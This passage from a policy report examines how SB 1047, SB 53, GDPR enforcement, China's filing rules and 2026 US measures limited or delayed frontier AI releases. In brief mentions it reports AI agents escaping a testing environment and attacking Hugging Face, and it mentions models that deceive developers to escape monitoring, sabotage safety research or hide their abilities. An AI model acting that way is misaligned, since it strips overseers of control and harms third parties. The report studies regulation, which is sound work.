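- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

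A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that no well-known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the bill passed. California laws passed in 2024 normally took effect on 1 January 2025, so the first launch under the ban would probably have been xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

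Before release, the developer would have had to make the first assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It would not have needed anyone's permission to launch. The bill's Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as new compute thresholds, but would have had no say over individual models.

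The state would usually have learned of the assessment after the launch, because a company would have had 30 days from a model's release to send the Attorney General a signed statement with the outcome. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked each developer once a year. To stop a launch beforehand, the Attorney General would have needed another source of information, such as an employee, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

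The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which the court could have used to stop a release. He could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, that is up to $10 million or $30 million. The penalties required actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, and would have been available only from 2026. The bill did not place these limits on injunctions.

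SB 1047 would therefore have been a binding limit, though not a system of prior approval. It would have banned unsafe releases, and a court could have enforced the ban. The only test it failed was legal force, because it never became law.

### The arguments and the veto

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, argued that governments tend to wait for a technology to do harm and then regret it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies warning of risks as severe as human extinction. The statement did not address the bill, but if harms on that scale are possible, a penalty afterwards is a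 poor substitute for withholding the model.

OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as the industry's global hub at "tremendous risk".

Brookings (2024) noted that descriptions of the bill ranged from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and attributed part of the disagreement to misrepresentations of its text. Both labels have some basis, since the developer would have assessed its own model but a court could have overruled that assessment.

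Two objections do follow from the bill's text. One is that "unreasonable risk" is hard to determine before a launch. The British and American institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 that autumn declined to say whether it was safe to release, and under SB 1047 a developer would have had to answer much the same question while facing a possible lawsuit. The other is that the ban took account of the risk from modified copies as well as from the original, so a company that published its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. That would have burdened Meta more than a company that sold access only through an API. But a ban is arguably most useful for downloadable models, because nobody can recall published weights.

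Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that regulation should be based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

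Newsom did not oppose regulating release in principle. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Wiener had a point, because meeting the first objection would mean covering more models, while meeting the second would mean covering fewer uses. The first objection is stronger, since OpenAI's small o1-mini, released that month, had already shown how capable a model below the threshold could be. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost requirement, so models that cost less would have stayed exempt however capable they became. The second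 objection, about basic functions, is weaker because a model able to help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for basic tasks such as writing emails.

### SB 53: a report by launch day

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

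The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047 but without the cost requirement. Newsom had criticized compute thresholds in his SB 1047 veto message but still signed SB 53, so he probably objected less to the threshold than to the duties attached to it.

Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is short and includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things. Large developers (those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates) must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement by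 including this information in a system card.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the law lets the company set the danger thresholds.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
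| Other size condition | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| Main duty at release | Keep back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a transparency report |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Injunction against a release | Yes | None provided |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 |

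Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 17 hours of revenue. SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller developer that releases a model without publishing its short report.

SB 53 fixes one weakness of the White House and Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for safety reports. If the law had been in force and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have broken it by publishing the first model card 22 days after launch. Google might have argued that the release was "experimental" and so fell under SB 53's exemption for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would have been hard to defend for a model open to the general public.

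But SB 53 was not yet in force. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law's duties apply to new or substantially modified models deployed after 1 January 2026. Developers could still launch without a report in the 94 days between Newsom's signing and that date. SB 1047 never took effect, so neither bill legally limited a frontier release in 2023–2025.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has been a binding but slight limit on large developers, because a company can meet its release condition by publishing a document on launch day. New York's RAISE Act originally contained a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

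### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to comply with a published framework could restrict a launch more than the report does. If a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model without extra safeguards, SB 53 makes that promise legally binding.

The first dispute over this duty came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticized companies' Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required for that category. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated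 California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

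The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the framework was not ambiguous at all.

OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document that exempted its new model from the rule, which invites suspicion even if the explanation is honest. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. But a developer can change its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so OpenAI could apparently have rewritten the disputed sentence before the launch and explained the change afterwards. Tyler Johnston,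 who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to change its framework or add the safeguards before launch, and adding them might have delayed the model. OpenAI instead launched the model based on its own reading. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official action over the launch has since become public.

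### California's suit against OpenAI

The state did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) and added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

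The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the same two grounds. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a lawyer could try to use it to bring in a breach of SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework. But he uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading.

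The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if its behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty to publish a report did not apply either, because OpenAI had not released the experimental models.

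The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and give up any profits from them. SB 53 provides only for the penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

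In his complaint, Bonta objects to how OpenAI tests models but acknowledges that it puts safeguards on the ones it releases. An order to test more carefully could still delay a future launch. Four days before Bonta filed his complaint, advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Like Bonta, they used the Unfair Competition Law, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

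### Did the threat of SB 1047 change anything?

A bill can influence companies without becoming law. They may adopt its requirements early to be ready, or adopt milder ones to persuade legislators that the bill is unnecessary. SB 1047 passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so the leading developers had good reason to prepare for it.

SB 1047 does not explain well why developers published safety frameworks, though it would have required them to write and publish something similar. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published its first version that December, before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the Seoul deadline of February 2025, more than four months after the veto. The Seoul commitments explain that timing better, although legislation was still possible, as SB 53 was already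 before the legislature that January. When the legislature passed SB 53 later in 2025, it found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice voluntarily.

The US AI Safety Institute announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, the same day that the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval. An agreement with a federal institute helps a company argue that a state law is unnecessary, and Newsom mentioned the institute's work in his veto message. A year later, with SB 53 pending, OpenAI (2025) openly made a similar argument, encouraging California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature adopted only a small part of this proposal, allowing developers to meet the incident-reporting duties through equivalent federal rules.

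OpenAI's letter shows that the company saw voluntary agreements as a possible substitute for state regulation, but not that it signed the 2024 agreement for that reason. The two parties had presumably negotiated for some time, and the shared date may be a coincidence.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A plan from spring 2024 that added tests or moved a launch because of SB 1047 would be close to proof, especially if the company dropped the change after the veto. Without such a plan, one could check whether, while SB 1047 was pending, only the developers who expected to cross its threshold became more cautious. For release dates, there is not even a suggestive coincidence. No developer is known to have blamed SB 1047 for a late launch, although the bill's opponents would have had good reason to publicize one.

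## Delays caused by European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law, delayed several frontier launches. No frontier launch is known to have been delayed by the AI Act or California's bills. The GDPR began to apply in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. It covers the processing of personal data, which means collecting, storing or using almost any information about an identifiable person. Britain kept a very similar law after it left the EU.

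AI companies process personal data when they train models on facts about real people, taken from the web or from users' posts, and when people type personal information into their chatbots. In both cases, a company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data.

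The national regulators that enforce the GDPR can order a company to limit or stop its data processing. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so such an order shuts the service down. The GDPR's duties apply to processing data rather than releasing a model, but this makes little difference for a chatbot, which starts processing users' data on launch day.

Companies don't need a regulator's permission to launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) oversees Google, Meta and X for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In the foreword to the DPC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its chairperson wrote that the DPC regularly talks to companies before they launch products but does not give "advance approval" of their plans. A company can therefore launch while the DPC is still asking questions. But the company may have to withdraw a service people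 are already using if its answers are poor, so it may prefer to wait.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had not informed people that it was gathering their data and had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much of it (ANSA, *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting*, 2023). The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to Italy (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

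OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. Six days later the authority set out its terms in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had done seven things, all due by 30 April:

1. publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
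2. let those people object to this use
3. let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased
4. show users the notice before they signed up or logged back in
5. stop relying on a contract as its legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
6. let users object to training on their conversations, if it chose legitimate interest
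7. ask Italian users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of May.

Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 28 April. OpenAI had met the regulators’ terms in 17 days, and Italians had been without the service for about four weeks. None of the terms required the company to retrain its model or test it for dangerous capabilities.

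Italy could act alone because OpenAI then had no office in the EU. If a company has its main European base in one EU country, that country's regulator takes the lead for the whole EU. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) its lead regulator, according to the law firm William Fry's note *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report*.

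The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because of a dispute over jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The fine took 19 months to impose, whereas the emergency order took ChatGPT offline in Italy within days.

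### Google's Bard

Google planned to open Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, to EU users in June 2023. It had already launched the chatbot in 180 countries, according to Business Post's *EU launch of Google’s AI tool delayed by Irish regulator*. In the week of the planned launch, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had received no detailed briefing and seen no supporting documents. It announced that Bard "will not now launch this week", according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool*.

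In The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023), the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that Google had told his office of its launch plan in May, that the office had sent back a detailed set of questions, and that "Google paused the launch". Business Post wrote that the regulator had "blocked" the launch, but Doyle mentioned no formal order.

Google had good reason to take the questions seriously. Italy had blocked ChatGPT, the main competitor to Google's chatbot, that spring. In May, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of personal data to the United States, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

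Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, about a month late. By then Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, let users opt out of having their conversations reviewed, and agreed to send the DPC a report after three months.

Bard is the clearest case of a government delaying a launch. Google missed its planned date and changed the product before launching, and the regulator, the DPC, confirmed the reason. But the law probably didn't cause all of the delay. If Google had sent its documents months earlier, the DPC might have finished its questions by June.

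On 15 June the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), asked Google for its data protection assessments of Bard and the underlying model, PaLM 2. Bard was already available in Britain, so the request did not delay its launch there. A regulator's questions can delay a launch if the company wants to answer them first, but after the launch the regulator usually needs an order to make the product unavailable.

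### Meta and X

Meta's dispute with the DPC was about training AI models on its users' data. Meta told the regulator of this plan in March 2024 and said it would rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. After the DPC raised concerns, Meta agreed to notify users directly and give them at least four weeks to object. The notices went out in May, and the DPC soon heard that some people could not open the objection form and others got error messages.

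In June the DPC asked Meta to pause training on EU users' data while European regulators considered whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for it, and Meta agreed. The DPC then requested an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national regulators. The Board took 14 weeks to agree on a position, which it published in December. For half a year, Meta could not have known for certain what the regulators would accept.

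The DPC had asked Meta only to stop training, but Meta also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, until March 2025, saying the assistant would be second-rate there without European data. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the image-capable models, but not the text-only ones.

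X, formerly Twitter, refused a similar request that summer. It had promised safeguards before training the chatbot Grok on its users' posts, including a way for users to opt out. In July 2024 the DPC learned that training had begun before the safeguards were complete, and it asked X to stop. On 8 August the DPC applied to Ireland's High Court, the first time it had used a law that lets a judge suspend or prohibit data processing. During the proceedings X agreed to stop using the data, and it later deleted the datasets.

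The Grok case concerned training data, not a launch date, but it shows why a company might agree to wait when the DPC asks, even though the request has no legal force. Meta had agreed two months earlier, before the DPC had ever used this power.

### How common were the delays?

GovAI's study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is the best attempt to count such cases. In that sample, delays relative to the US launch date were worse in the EU than in the UK.

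| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days (web app only) | None |

The study's total of 68 late or missing releases apparently adds EU cases (11% of 375 models, or about 41) to UK cases (7%, or about 26). A model that was late or missing in both places would then count twice, so the total doesn't show that 68 of the 375 models, or 18%, were late or missing in Europe.

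GovAI attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three cases were in neither group. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. Images, audio and live video seemed to face greater barriers than text, which fits Meta's decision to withhold only its image-capable Llama models.

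The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, although its rules for AI models had applied for only ten months of the period. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reported their warning that enforcing the Act could create barriers later.

Delays generally became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become better at complying and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how the law applies to language models.

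The 71-day delay affected Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model at the time. Only the web app was late. If Anthropic's training data had been the problem, the API should have been late too. The cause was more likely specific to the web app, such as how Anthropic handled consumers' conversations, or an ordinary business reason.

### How GovAI assigned causes

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. These sources are quite good for Bard, because the regulator and Google both commented at the time. When a minor model reached Europe three weeks late, the only explanation may be a brief remark from the company, if there is one at all.

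Naming one primary cause can also overstate how long a law delayed a release. Suppose a company needs six weeks to settle its legal questions in Europe and five weeks to translate its app, and does both at once. The model comes out six weeks late, and regulation counts as the primary cause because the legal work took longest. But without the law, the model would still have been five weeks late, so the law added only one week.

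The percentages are also a poor measure of how much Europeans missed, because each model counts as one case whether it arrived late or never arrived, and whether it was a small variant or a company's flagship.

The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. Language is another possible reason, since a product built for Americans doesn't need to be translated for Britain. But the rounded percentages imply that the EU had 12 to 18 more cases than the UK, and GovAI found only nine cases across both places with a mainly non-regulatory cause. Unless GovAI misjudged several cases, language and similar causes cannot explain the whole gap.

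### Were companies using regulation as an excuse?

OpenAI was under a formal order when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, so the company was not using the law as an excuse for a commercial decision. Google probably wasn't doing so with Bard either, because the regulator also attributed that delay to data protection law.

Markeviciute reports that companies most often blame delays on the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for large platforms), the AI Act and data protection law. GovAI found good evidence that data protection law caused delays, but not that the other two did. Companies therefore seem to have blamed those two more than the launch record justifies, at least for language models.

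Meta delayed or withheld a larger share of its models than any of the other three companies in the study. All four had to comply with the same European laws, so the laws alone cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that Meta wanted to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, which gave regulators more to object to. Another is that Meta was more willing to withhold products, perhaps to put pressure on European lawmakers.

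Meta withheld Meta AI from European users for about nine months while its competitors served them. That was a lot to give up just to make a point, which makes Meta's legal explanation more believable. Meta lost much less by keeping the Llama models out of the EU, since it gives the weights away, and no regulator is known to have asked it to withhold them. The legal uncertainty was real in both cases, but the decision about Llama looks more like Meta's own choice.

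Some of GovAI's 56 cases may therefore belong in another category. But even if half did, 28 would remain, some with strong evidence.

### Late in Europe, but not late everywhere

None of these delays changed when a model first came out anywhere in the world. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy intervened, and people in 180 countries could already use Bard. Developers outside the EU could download Meta's image-capable Llama models on the day Meta released them.

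A regional delay can work well when a government wants to protect its own residents' data. Italy and Ireland both obtained changes before the service opened or returned. But a month's delay in the EU does very little to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, because people in other countries can still misuse the model, and a licence that excludes Europeans does not stop someone from sending a downloaded copy across a border.

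Data protection law therefore limited when some AI services could operate in Europe, but it did not limit the first release of a frontier model. The companies in these cases are American and could launch first in the United States, where no general federal privacy law gave a regulator similar powers to stop them.

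## Approval before release and forced withdrawal: China from 2023, the United States in 2026

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a government review before opening a chatbot to the general public, which makes China the main working example of prior approval. European data protection authorities can shut a chatbot down, but companies do not need their consent to launch one. The United States had no comparable approval requirement between 2023 and 2025. In June 2026, its government forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model worldwide and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. These events fall outside the period and serve only as a comparison.

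### China's filing requirement

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that only develop such technology, or use it internally, are exempt.

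Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That wording comes from older internet rules and in practice covers nearly any general chatbot open to the public.

A filing works in practice as approval, though it is formally weaker than a licence because the company submits information and the authority records it. A company tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with documents on its training data and its lists of blocked keywords. Officials test the model with their own questions, then send the file to the national office. The company opens the service to the public only after the regulator has accepted the filing.

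Official guidance from February 2024 asks companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The first risk the guidance lists is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Chinese officials were therefore largely checking what a chatbot would say about politics, while the British and American institutes tested whether models could help with weapons or hacking.

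Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only invited testers and business customers could use it for five and a half months, until Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the Measures took effect. SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax opened their chatbots on the same day, and Alibaba followed on 13 September with Tongyi Qianwen, which it had first shown in April. Five competitors would be very unlikely to finish their products on the same day, so the regulator almost certainly set the date.

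Regulation may account for only part of the 168 days between Ernie Bot's presentation and its opening. Baidu used recorded demonstrations in March, so the product may not have been ready. The Measures were also not yet in force for the first 152 days. But in April the regulator published a draft that required a security assessment before any public launch, and a large Chinese company would have been rash to ignore it.

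Later approvals came in batches. The regulator had approved more than 40 models in four rounds by late January 2024, and 302 services by the end of that year. Approval had evidently become routine, although these totals leave out companies that were still waiting or had given up. Batches can also cause delays, since a company that just misses one round may have to wait for the next.

The requirement applies to public services, so it didn't stop developers from publishing model weights. Zhipu released the weights of a small model in March 2023 and Baichuan did the same in June, months before either company opened its chatbot. The requirement therefore delayed public chatbots in China, but not necessarily the first release of the models behind them. The chatbots released in August 2023 probably didn't run on frontier models, as GPT-4 was still well ahead.

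### India's two-week experiment

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users that a model's output might be unreliable.

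For two weeks, the Indian ministry's advisory appeared to require prior approval. But it was not a law, nobody had set up a procedure for granting permission, and no company seems to have changed the date of a frontier launch because of it.

### The American voluntary review

The Trump administration, which had revoked Executive Order 14110, became more cautious after April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 6 May, NIST announced that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST later removed the announcement without explanation, according to CIO Dive.

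Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have allowed the government up to 90 days to review new models. He decided against it that day, saying it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. Technology executives and some of his advisers had thought 90 days too long. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called this a game changer because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* on the conservative media site NewsBusters.

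Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Participating developers may work with officials to choose which trusted partners get early access.

Those partners get the model only after the government's 30 days, so the public may have to wait longer. If a company gives the government 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public launch comes 44 days after officials first get access. Sacks is right that this need not delay the launch, but only if the company would have spent those 44 days testing anyway.

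A company that skips the review breaks no law. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advised clients that the government had no veto and developers kept control of their release dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also criticised the lack of guidance on what would happen if a review found a threat.

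Some observers thought a president could not go beyond voluntary review without Congress. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" and contrasted it with China's compulsory filings. He saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for compelling companies to submit their models. Within days, the Commerce Department found another way to control access to one model.

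### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

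Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, although the letter did not forbid it to serve Americans. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so others can at least check its claim.

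Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the action was based on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had made the assessment, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see why a model with such safeguards had to be withdrawn overnight, unless officials had evidence they did not share or thought even a small gap too dangerous.

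Politics may also have played a part. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* pointed out that Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration by refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The public record doesn't show how much this mattered.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

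To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to work alongside the testers. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department said it lifted the controls because of Anthropic's commitments, including an agreement to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those commitments.

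Lutnick's letter ordered a stop to Fable 5 after its release on 9 June, so it did not delay that launch. The terms for lifting the order, however, are likely to affect Anthropic's later launches.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's legal basis was weak enough that a court might have struck the order down. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence. He cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on military intelligence users in particular countries.

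One difficulty is that a person who uses a chatbot never receives the model. The user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

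The Commerce Department could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because programmers can also work backwards from finished software to something like its source code, but the export rules do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also notes that the rule on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

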